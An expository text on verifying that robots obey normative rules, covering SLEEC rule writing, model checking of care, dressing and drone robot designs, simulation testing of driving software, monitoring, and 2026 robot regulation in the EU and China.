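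A process has a set of traces, which are the sequences of events it allows. In ordinary CSP, a design refines a specification if every trace of the design is also a trace of the specification:

traces(*design*) ⊆ traces(*specification*)

This test is too strict for norms. Rule2 requires the drone to sound its alarm within two seconds if someone is near when the camera starts. As a process, Rule2 reads `personNearby` straight after `CameraStart` and includes no wind measurement. A drone that also measured the wind, or that looked for people just before the camera started, would fail the test even if it always warned people in time.

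Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore define conformance differently. A design conforms to a rule *r* if, for every trace *t*₁ of the design, *r* has a trace *t*₂ such that:

- *t*₁ and *t*₂ contain the events of *r* in the same order and at the same times, ignoring all other events
- at each of those events, the measures that *r* uses have the same values in both traces.

The drone can now take any measurements in any order. But the second condition compares the rule's values with the values the design has read, not with the actual situation, so a drone that fails to detect a bystander can still conform to Rule2.

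A design can also conform because a rule's trigger never occurs. If the fall detector in a model of the care robot ALMI never fired, the model would have no trace in which the robot failed to call for help. A robot that has frozen will also never break a ban. To catch this, *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents software that can also check whether the ALMI model gets stuck.

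### A late emergency call

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with a candidate design for ALMI in which the robot finishes its current task before it deals with an emergency. R3 gives the robot four minutes to call emergency support after a fall if the user assents. The model checker finds this counterexample, in which each tock is a minute:

| Minutes after the fall | Events |
|---|---|
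| Before the fall | It is meal time, the user is free, the robot informs the user and starts fetching ingredients |
| 0 | `HumanOnFloor` |
| 3 | `AbandonFetchingIngredients` |
| 5 | The user assents, `CallEmergencySupport` |

The robot breaks R3 at the fifth tock. It spends three minutes on the ingredients and needs two more before it calls. If it dropped the ingredients at once, it would call after two minutes, so the engineers have to change how the robot abandons tasks that can wait.

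Testing could easily miss this fault. If the robot spends ten minutes a day fetching ingredients and testers stage 100 falls at random times of day, there is about a 50% chance that none happens during those ten minutes. The model checker checks what happens after a fall at every point in the model, including when the robot is fetching ingredients.

The length of a tock also matters. If tocks are a minute long and someone falls just after one, the robot could call nearly five minutes later and still pass a check for a four-minute limit, because only four tocks would have passed since the fall. Using seconds would fix this, but the limit would then take 240 tocks instead of 4. The measures can change at every tock, and ten yes-or-no measures have 1,024 combinations of values, so the number of states the checker has to explore can become enormous, a problem called state explosion. Getir Yaman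 and colleagues ran into it when they searched 21 rules for redundancy. When the deadlines were made eight times as long, the search hadn't finished after six hours.

Engineers can make the check faster by ruling out combinations of measures that they think can't occur, but each exclusion adds an assumption about the surroundings. They also have to set limits on numbers, because the checker can handle only a finite range. If an engineer limited the drone's temperature readings to between 0 and 35°C, the checker would never examine the exception in Rule4, which starts above 35°C.

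The times in the counterexample are also assumptions, because they come from the design. The dressing robot's model similarly assumes that the robot has 60 seconds to complete a call to support, including dialling and connecting. A proof based on that model doesn't apply in a house where the phone takes 90 seconds to connect, so somebody has to time real calls.

### The drone and the dressing robot

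Getir Yaman and colleagues tried the whole process on designs for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot. Five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology wrote most of the rules, and the researchers added some of their own.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written | 17 | 21 |
| Rules left after repairs | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |
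| Time for the checks | 14 seconds | 863 seconds, for four rules |

The researchers measured only the total time, not the number of states. The times are short enough for work done before a robot is built, but the researchers tested small designs on a server with two terabytes of memory.

The researchers checked only 7 of the 25 remaining rules. The others didn't apply to the designs, mostly because the experts had been encouraged to imagine extra capabilities. So the results don't show that either robot would follow its full set of rules.

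When its battery is critical, the drone must fly home, unless someone is nearby and the temperature is very high, in which case it must sound its alarm. The drone's design broke this rule because it sends the drone home without checking again for people. In an earlier check, the design also broke the ban on flying home within five minutes of an alarm. The drone sounded the alarm, its battery became critical a second later, and it flew home. The experts' final version of the ban applies only if the battery is charged, and the design satisfies it.

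The dressing robot's violation also depends on timing. If the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to agree on another attempt before it may call support. The design requires the robot to complete a call within a minute of a fall if the user agrees to it. In the counterexample, the user falls, the robot starts the call, and then the user abandons dressing, so the two-minute rule blocks the required call.

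A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, and the researchers concluded that the design should relax it. This seems the wrong fix, because it would make someone who has fallen wait because of a rule about getting dressed. A slower call would then break the robot's rule about falls, which also sets a one-minute limit. As with ALMI's calls about falls and fires, separate events would be better, so that the dressing rule couldn't delay help after a fall.

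The rule about falls has a problem of its own:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
unless not assentToSupportCalls
unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent to call support, except in an emergency. But in the York language, the last exception that holds decides the outcome. Here the emergency exception has no response, so the rule requires nothing in an emergency. The model checker correctly confirmed that the design satisfies this rule, but the rule doesn't express the norm. The design makes the call depend on assent, so the robot could still leave an unconscious person on the floor.

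Model checking is useful even if a robot is more likely to go wrong because a rule is bad or it fails to detect a fall than because its design breaks the rules. Both counterexamples involve design faults that better sensors wouldn't fix, and writing the rules precisely enough to check also makes mistakes like the one above easier to find.

### Proving that an agent chooses correctly

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues prove that an agent makes the right choice given its beliefs. Checking whether those beliefs are true requires other evidence, such as tests of the sensors.

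Benjumea and colleagues, who include Dennis, did this for the safety agent in Safe-ROS, which stops a nuclear inspection robot near obstacles. Writing B for "the agent believes", G for "always" and F for "eventually", they proved:

G( B(too_close) → F B(stopped) )

Their model checker runs the agent program itself along every possible path. This is an advantage over checking a diagram, because nobody has to show that a separate model matches the program. The York group can make a mismatch less likely by using existing tools to generate code from a RoboChart design. Neither method covers the software that turns laser readings into beliefs or measures.

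The Safe-ROS proof doesn't guarantee that the robot stops immediately, or even that it stops. The original requirement included the word "immediately", but the model checker can't handle time limits, so it became "eventually". An agent that waited an hour before stopping would satisfy the formula. The agent also doesn't measure its speed. Its only plan sends the stop command and then adds the belief `stopped`, so if the brakes failed, the agent would still believe that it had stopped, and the formula would still be true.

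Benjumea and colleagues also had to show that the stop command takes priority over the navigation software. They modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it blocks or forwards speed commands as designed.

The match between model and software matters here too, because the proof is about a Dafny version of the interceptor and the real one is written in Python. Benjumea and colleagues say the real interceptor lets the robot drive on once stop signals cease. In the Dafny version, a stop lasts until a message cancels it. The proof therefore doesn't cover the moment when the real robot starts moving again, which could be dangerous if the obstacle is still there.

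Even with these gaps, separating the agent's choices from its beliefs shows what evidence is missing. One team can measure how often the scanner detects an obstacle at 5 centimetres, another can test the brakes, and neither needs to understand the agent's program.

### Searching simulations for violations

Engineers can also test the complete driving software in a simulator to find scenes in which it breaks the law. Most random scenes would reveal no violation, so the search favours scenes with low robustness, where the car only narrowly obeys the law. Suppose a car stops 3 metres before a line in one scene and 0.5 metres before it in another. The search keeps the second scene and varies it, for example by adding rain or changing another car's speed, until the car crosses the line.

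*LawBreaker* (2022) applied this method to Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and found violations of 14 Chinese traffic laws. Version 6.0 broke more laws and had more accidents than version 5.0. It also broke one traffic-light rule that the search had not found version 5.0 breaking. Developers therefore need to repeat such tests after every update.

In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 12,800 of LawBreaker's scenes to propose new ones. A language model scores each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for how often it occurs on real roads. The search multiplies the two scores and divides by 4 to get a weight, which steers it towards violations that are both serious and common. Chi and colleagues compared ROMAN with LawBreaker and a third tool, ABLE, on Apollo 8.0, using 81 formulas from Chinese traffic law. The table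 gives the average number of violations per scene.

| Junction | LawBreaker | ABLE | ROMAN | Clauses that LawBreaker missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 4.90 | 9.12 | 9.86 | 5 |
| One-way roads | 3.44 | 7.23 | 8.07 | 9 |
| Two-way roads | 4.11 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8 |
| One-way and two-way roads | 6.78 | 7.07 | 7.15 | 4 |

The last column shows why finding no violations is weak evidence that a robot complies. At the two-way junction, LawBreaker found no violations of eight clauses, but ROMAN found scenes in which Apollo broke all eight. ABLE produced no overtaking violations in ten hours. A better search might find violations that ROMAN misses.

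The averages don't show how often Apollo breaks the law in ordinary traffic, because the tools search for difficult scenes. Some of the violations may also be legal. Chinese law permits a car to turn right at a red light if it doesn't obstruct anyone. The formula turns this permission into an obligation by requiring the car to exceed a certain speed once the conditions for turning are met, so a driver who waited for green would violate the formula. One of the clauses for which only ROMAN found violations is also a permission, which lets vehicles past the stop line proceed on yellow. A car that stops there may block the junction, but it isn't clear that stopping breaks this law.

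Chi and colleagues also chose the 81 formulas partly because the underlying laws were easy to express in signal temporal logic, so the search can't find violations of laws that are harder to formalise.

Other researchers are extending the search. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, which found more speeding and traffic-light violations, and slightly more stop-sign violations, in Apollo than the earlier tool DoppelTest. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (October 2026) combines evolutionary search with a language model. Tulcan and colleagues suggest generating test cases with their model checker for motorway driving.

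### Trials and monitoring

A simulator relies on assumptions about sensors, tyres and other drivers, so engineers also need tests on real machines. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* combines the two approaches in road tests with virtual traffic. The onboard monitor compared the cars' movements with requirements that a language model had derived from Chinese traffic law. Of the 20 driving systems tested, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing a double yellow line. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings.

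The researchers designed the 15 test scenes to provoke violations, so these figures aren't rates for normal driving. The monitor's task was also easier than it would be in ordinary traffic, because the simulation supplied the exact positions of the other road users. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings, which was important because in a separate test about a quarter of the language model's labels for where a law applies were wrong.

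Physical tests can establish an upper limit on a robot's failure rate, but showing that the rate is very low takes many trials. If a robot passes all of *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A care robot that responds correctly to 300 staged falls therefore probably fails less than 1% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 falls, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to falls like the staged ones. An actor who lies down on a clear floor is easier to detect than someone who has slipped between a bed and a wall.

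Monitoring continues the testing after the robot enters service. It can also show whether the model still matches the software. If the robot produces a sequence of events that the model doesn't allow, a proof about the model may no longer apply. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines this kind of monitoring against a CSP model with predictions about whether the system will violate a temporal logic formula.

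ALMI's late call shows why prediction is useful. An ordinary monitor would report the violation at the fifth tock, too late to prevent it. If the model includes the two minutes the robot needs between abandoning the ingredients and making the call, a predictive monitor could raise the alarm as soon as the robot had spent more than two minutes on the ingredients. A carer might then still be able to make the call on time.

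A monitor that relies on the robot's own fall detector can't reveal falls that the detector misses, so monitoring doesn't replace testing the robot's perception. An independent source, such as a carer's notes or a separate sensor in the room, would reveal some of them.

### Controllers that learn

Learned controllers weaken the premise that the model matches the software. Engineers write down the decisions in a RoboChart diagram or an agent program, whereas a neural network contains millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training. An engineer can draw a diagram of what the network is supposed to do, but a proof about the diagram gives little reason to think the network does it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* attributes many violations to training driving systems on examples without giving them the law explicitly.

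The match can also fail later. Getir Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can't fully verify a system before deployment if it keeps learning afterwards. The York group's 2026 tutorial, *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* by Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, still applies conformance checking to software design models.

Much of the recent work instead puts a small, verified program around the learned controller. In the proof, engineers can treat the controller as a process that may send any command at any time. If the combined system still obeys the rule, it will do so whatever the network has learned. The Dafny proof for Safe-ROS does this by covering every possible speed command. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* uses RoboChart to model a similar safety wrapper for a nuclear inspection robot, which responds to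 radiation levels graded green, amber and red.

The rules may also change while the robot is in service, as they can for the firefighting drones in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). A proof made with the old rules doesn't cover the new ones, so engineers have to repeat the check.

A verified wrapper works best for bans, because it can block a forbidden command from any controller. Duties are harder to guarantee because the controller might not act, in which case the wrapper has to perform the duty itself. A wrapper can call an ambulance using a phone connection and a timer, but it can't help someone with a stiff shoulder into a coat within two minutes, because only the learned controller has that skill. Evidence that the robot fulfils such a duty has to come from trials and monitoring.

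## Putting rule-governed robots into service

A robot that has passed its checks and trials still has to comply with the law where it works. The law mostly regulates the companies that build, sell and run robots, so only some legal requirements can become directives. Others concern equipment, paperwork or how developers train the robot.

### The law at the end of 2026

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) explains that the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, regardless of changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act. Most of the regulation concerns physical safety, but its Annex III also covers machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space. Where relevant, they must also respond to people appropriately and tell their operators, in a way they can understand, what they will do and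 why.

The limit on movement is easy to write as a formula, G(position ∈ permitted area), but the limit on tasks first needs a "counts as" rule. If a care robot's defined task is to help with meals, somebody has to decide whether that includes picking up a walking stick the user dropped on the way to the table. The word "appropriately" gives a manufacturer no more guidance than a principle such as dignity does.

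Technical standards usually supply the missing detail, but those for humanoid robots are late. A trade-magazine guide that Le Fil Robotique summarised in September 2026 covered five texts on humanoid and legged robots that ISO, the international standards body, had not yet published. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that have to keep their balance, had no publication date, and a new edition of ISO 13482, on service robots, was awaiting final approval. The delay matters because cutting the power, the usual way to stop a machine near people, can make a two-legged robot fall on them. Buyers also have to know how they will use the robot, since the same humanoid can come under different standards on a production line and in a service job.

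The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Ships, adopted in 2026, ties autonomous ships to the existing collision rules, as Lercher and colleagues note. Under the International Maritime Organization's roadmap, this first version is voluntary, and a mandatory code is due to take effect in 2032. Because the code relies on the existing rules, their gaps also affect autonomous ships. For example, the rules don't specify what angle counts as "head-on", and a ship's duties to several other ships can conflict.

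China published ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) describes them as a reference for research institutions and researchers, so they do not bind a robot's owner. *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, under the guidelines, robots should carry a clear sign that they are robots and must not imitate people in misleading ways. People must also be able to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary.

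Two days later, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. 法治日报's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* gives the comment period as 3 to 9 December. The ministry is seeking comments on a plan to write the standard, so it is not yet law and its wording may change. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids, and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. In August, the ministry had proposed at least 100 key standards for the humanoid industry by 2028, according to RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

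The Chinese proposals show how differently legal requirements translate into engineering:

| Requirement | What engineers can turn it into | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that it is a robot whenever it is switched on | A directive | How often, and by voice, light or label |
| Delete stored data within a set time | A directive with a deadline | The number of days |
| Get the user's confirmation before intimate contact | A directive | A definition of "intimate" |
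| Let the user turn off the emotional mode with one touch | A button and a directive to obey it | A list of what belongs to that mode |
| Carry a tamper-proof identifier | Hardware and a register | Someone to run the register |
| Do not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment | A limit on training | Access to the training objectives |
| Limit excessive emotional companionship | No obvious form | A measure of "excessive" |

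### Confirmation before intimate contact

The contact clause looks like the easiest social norm in the proposal to write down, because it concerns a definite act and a definite answer. The user must actively confirm, which settles one "counts as" question at once, since ten seconds of silence is not a confirmation. A first attempt in the York language might be:

```
when ContactPlanned
then not BeginContact within 10 minutes
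unless userConfirmed
```

This rule fails because the robot reads `userConfirmed` as soon as it plans the contact, before it has asked. If the user says yes five seconds later, the ban still lasts ten minutes. The check has to come just before the touch, and the question needs its own rule. The user must also be able to change their mind:

```
C1  when ContactPlanned then AskUser within 5 seconds

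C2  when AboutToTouch
    then not BeginContact within 30 seconds
    unless userConfirmed
    unless emergency

C3  when UserWithdraws then EndContact within 1 second
    unless supportingWeight then LowerUser within 10 seconds
```

The last exception to C2's ban lets the robot drag an unconscious person away from a fire. C3 needs its exception because a robot lifting someone out of the bath would drop them if it let go within a second.

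| Name | Kind | What the robot can sense | What it cannot sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ContactPlanned` | event | That its own plan includes touching a person | Whether the touch is intimate |
| `AskUser` | event | That it has asked | Whether the user understood |
| `AboutToTouch` | event | The distance between its hand and the person | A touch it did not plan, such as brushing past |
| `BeginContact` | event | Pressure, where it has touch sensors | Contact anywhere else on its body |
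| `userConfirmed` | measure | A spoken yes or a pressed button in the last minute | Whether the user felt free to refuse |
| `UserWithdraws` | event | "Stop", or a push | Discomfort that the user does not show |
| `EndContact` | event | That the pressure has gone | Whether the user still feels crowded |
| `emergency` | measure | Smoke, a fall, no reply to a question | Many medical emergencies |
| `supportingWeight` | measure | The load on its arms | Whether the user could stand unaided |
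| `LowerUser` | event | That it has lowered the user and let go | Whether the user is comfortable there |

Sensors cannot detect intimacy, because it depends on what people take a touch to mean. A hand on the back can be a greeting, a medical examination or an advance. Engineers could use a map of the body and require confirmation before the robot touches certain areas or hugs anyone. That rule would be easy to test, but it would treat a wash by a care robot like a caress, and customs differ on whether a stranger may touch someone's arm. The safest rule would make the robot ask before every planned touch, but this would exhaust someone who needs help with every button of a shirt. The robot could instead ask once for the whole job and apply C3 if the person objects.

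The robot must also accept consent only from the person it will touch. A daughter who bought the robot should not be able to approve a hug for her mother, and the software must not mistake a yes from the television for the user's. The robot may also mishear the user. If a user refuses contact five times a day and the robot mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a yes, it will touch that person against their will about twice a year. In 10,000 homes, that makes 50 unwanted contacts a day. Requiring a button press as well as a spoken yes would prevent most of them, but some of the people who most need physical care can't press a button.

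### Why excessive companionship is harder

Experts and regulators were already calling for clear ethical limits on companion robots in July, as China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports. But "limit excessive emotional companionship" has no trigger. No single conversation is excessive, and the harm, if there is any, builds up over months. An engineer could write this:

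```
when ChatStarts and chatHoursThisWeek > 20
then SuggestBreak within 1 minute
```

The robot can follow the rule perfectly by counting hours, but hours are a poor measure of whether it is replacing human company. A housebound widower may talk to his robot for 25 hours a week and still see his daughter every day, while a teenager may talk to one for only ten hours and have stopped seeing friends. To distinguish the two, the robot would have to know what each person would be doing without it, and monitoring someone's friendships closely enough to guess would violate their privacy.

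*我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026) reports that China's ethics guidelines for intelligent robot research and development require developers to assess the risks that users will become attached, become dependent or find it difficult to leave. Developers must also provide ways to end an interaction or a relationship, and must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. An auditor can check this last requirement by reading the training objectives, without needing a sensor or a definition of "excessive".

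Developers could satisfy the rule and still produce a robot that fosters dependence. If they train the robot on users' ratings, and attached users give higher ratings, the robot may learn to make people attached even though nobody set that as a goal. Auditors would therefore also need to follow real users over several months. The off switch for the emotional mode helps people who notice the problem and want to stop, but they may not be the people most at risk.

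### Driverless cars and the closed freeway

Driverless cars have met far more real situations than humanoids have, and they show how a robot can be safe by one measure yet still break important norms. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), in Fortune, reports the company's statement that there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week after the ban, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

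According to Waymo's own analysis, reported in the same Fortune article, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

These crash figures are strong evidence about injuries, but they barely show whether cars obey road closures. A car can drive through a closed section many times without hurting anyone, and none of those violations would appear in the figures. The norm against entering closed sections exists because workers may be behind the next barrier. A regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act until a car hit a worker.

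Looking only at violations would also be a mistake, because more passengers might be injured if a total ban led them to switch to human drivers. California's decision to bar the cars only from freeways takes both violations and injuries into account, although Waymo's overall crash figure doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways.

### Orders given on the spot

Researchers take their formal traffic rules from statutes, but a police officer can create a new duty by raising a hand. Hohfeld called this kind of legal ability a power. Under section 36 of the German road traffic regulations, police signals override every other rule and sign, though drivers must still take care. A rulebook can put "obey police orders" near the top, just below avoiding harm, but it can't list in advance what officers will order.

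The car first has to recognise that somebody has given an order. Patrol cars that hold back traffic may drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on. If a car's software classes them as slow vehicles, its overtaking rules may permit it to pass, and a formal check would approve the manoeuvre. It is not known whether this happened in California, but a car could disobey the police in this way without breaking any rule as its software applies it. The software lacks a constitutive rule under which patrol cars in that formation count as an order to stay behind.

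An engineer could store each order as a temporary directive with four parts: who gave it, what it requires, where it applies and when it ends. The end is often the hardest to determine. Cones may stay on the verge after the work has finished, and an officer who has stopped the traffic may walk away without waving it on. The car can contact a remote operator, but if it stops in a freeway lane to wait for a reply, it creates another danger. A cautious car is also easy to abuse, since anyone with a reflective jacket and a few cones could stop it.

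Rare mistakes become frequent in a large fleet. Suppose one ride in 10,000 meets an order of this kind and the cars misread one order in 100. At half a million rides a week, they would meet 50 orders a week and disobey one about every two weeks. Because the cars share software, several can make the same mistake at the same closure, but one update corrects every car. Repairs can still take time. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), in Carscoops.

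Authorities can also send orders in a form that software reads directly. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets emergency officials mark an area electronically, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This removes the need to interpret gestures at a large fire or flood. It helps less when an officer suddenly waves a car away from a burning lorry, so cars will need to handle both electronic orders and gestures.

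### Changing the rules after delivery

A household robot may work for years, during which the law, its software and its user's needs will change. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the operator nor the machine's own learning may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. A business can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it alters a machine in a way that the manufacturer did not plan and that makes new protective measures necessary.

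The Chinese guidelines require a new risk assessment after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting. Developers must keep records and, where necessary, repeat the ethical review (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). Moving a robot from a hotel lobby to a nursing home would therefore require a new assessment, even if its code stayed the same.

If every small preference required a new review, few people would be able to adapt a robot to their customs. Partis and colleagues (2025) address this problem of adapting a robot to its user without losing the properties that engineers have checked. Calinescu and colleagues also include controlled adaptation to new requirements in their process. How much engineers have to check again depends on the kind of change. If a user adds a rule *u*, the permitted behaviours become:

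ℒ(*Rules* + *u*) = ℒ(*Rules*) ∩ ℒ(*u*)

Adding a rule can only shrink the set of behaviours open to the robot or leave it unchanged, so any behaviour the old rules excluded stays excluded. But the new rule may conflict with an old one or stop the robot from doing something it is meant to do. For example, a total ban on entering the bathroom would stop it from helping a user who slips in the shower.

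A new exception can enlarge the set, so engineers have to repeat the checks for feared behaviour as well.

| Change | Who could make it | What engineers need to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A setting within a range they have already checked, such as volume | The user | Nothing |
| An additional ban | The user, with a warning about its effects | Conflicts, lost functions, and whether the design obeys it |
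| An exception to an existing rule | The manufacturer, after consulting the people affected | All the rules and the design |
| A new legal requirement | The manufacturer | All the rules and the design, and what the robot is doing when the change takes effect |

A robot can follow many customs without a new rule. If ALMI's user fasts during Ramadan, a carer only has to move `MealTime` from noon to after sunset, and the rule that the robot must announce meals within ten minutes can stay as it is. The engineers' proof still holds if their model allowed meals at any hour. A user who never wants the robot to hug them can also set that once, because the setting only adds a ban. But a settings menu shouldn't let users consent to all hugs in advance, because the robot would then skip the question that the Chinese clause is meant to require.

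A robot also needs rules about who may change its settings. In a care home, the resident, a relative, a nurse and the manufacturer may all want to adjust the same robot. A nurse may need to set meal times but should not be able to turn off the requirement that a resident confirm contact. Software can enforce such limits by giving each person specific powers, as eFLINT does for legal duties.

### Robots that cross borders

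Ships have an advantage because their collision rules are international. A car can drive into a place with different rules within minutes. In California, it may normally turn right at a red light after stopping. In New York City, it may do so only where a sign permits it. In Germany, it needs a green arrow sign and must stop first. The car therefore needs a set of rules for each jurisdiction and a reliable way to tell which one applies, even in a tunnel that crosses the border.

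Manufacturers could avoid switching rules between places by applying the strictest rule everywhere. A car that never turned right on red would be legal in all three places, but slower. This works for permissions, which nobody has to use, but not when one place requires what another forbids. If one country required a robot to keep video of every accident and another banned it from filming people without consent, no single rule would satisfy both.

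The rules can also change while a robot is performing a task. A delivery robot might legally start recording and then cross a boundary into an area where recording is illegal. Like an enforcer that receives new rules while it runs, the robot needs a directive for the changeover, such as to stop recording before it crosses.

### Records and responsibility

After an incident, investigators need to know what the robot sensed, which rules it was using and who had changed them. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines that can keep such records. Software-based safety systems in machines that learn must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, and the log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. China plans a separate mandatory standard on data recording for humanoid robots.

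These duties pull against privacy rules, including the time limits on stored data in China's proposed ethics standard. Take the recording of a user's reply to C1. A first version of the deletion rule might be:

```
when ReplyRecorded then DeleteRecording within 30 days
unless complaintOpen
```

The robot reads `complaintOpen` straight after the reply, when nobody has complained yet. If the user complains a week later, the rule still requires the robot to destroy the evidence. Two rules that check later would avoid this:

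```
when RetentionEnds then DeleteRecording within 1 day
unless complaintOpen

when ComplaintClosed then DeleteRecording within 1 day
```

`RetentionEnds` would come from a timer set to 29 days. A manufacturer could protect privacy further by storing only the values of measures, such as `userConfirmed = true`, instead of sound. But nobody could tell from that log whether the robot had misheard a "no", so a better compromise is to keep the recording briefly, encrypt it and let only an investigator open it.

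The identifier in the proposed Chinese standard is meant to let authorities trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. A platform launched in Beijing in June 2026 can already give each humanoid an identity that lasts from development to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). An identifier shows which robot was involved and who made it, but not whose decision caused the violation.

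If a robot hugs someone who refused, its speech recogniser may have misheard, which is the manufacturer's fault. The care home may not have installed an update, or a relative may have confirmed in the resident's place. The robot may also have correctly followed a rule that its writers should have written differently. Li Tao of Nankai University, whom 刘 quotes, reads the Chinese guidelines as making humans ultimately responsible. On that reading, a court can't blame the robot but still has to decide which humans are responsible, and a log of rule changes with names and dates would help it decide.

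Liability law covers only some of these cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects that its own updates introduce. But it compensates people for harm such as injury or damaged property. A hug against someone's will may cause neither, and the cars that entered the closed freeway reportedly hurt nobody. The authorities need powers over the company itself to deal with such violations. In California, Assembly Bill 1777 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. A regulator can also restrict where the fleet may drive, as California did with Waymo.
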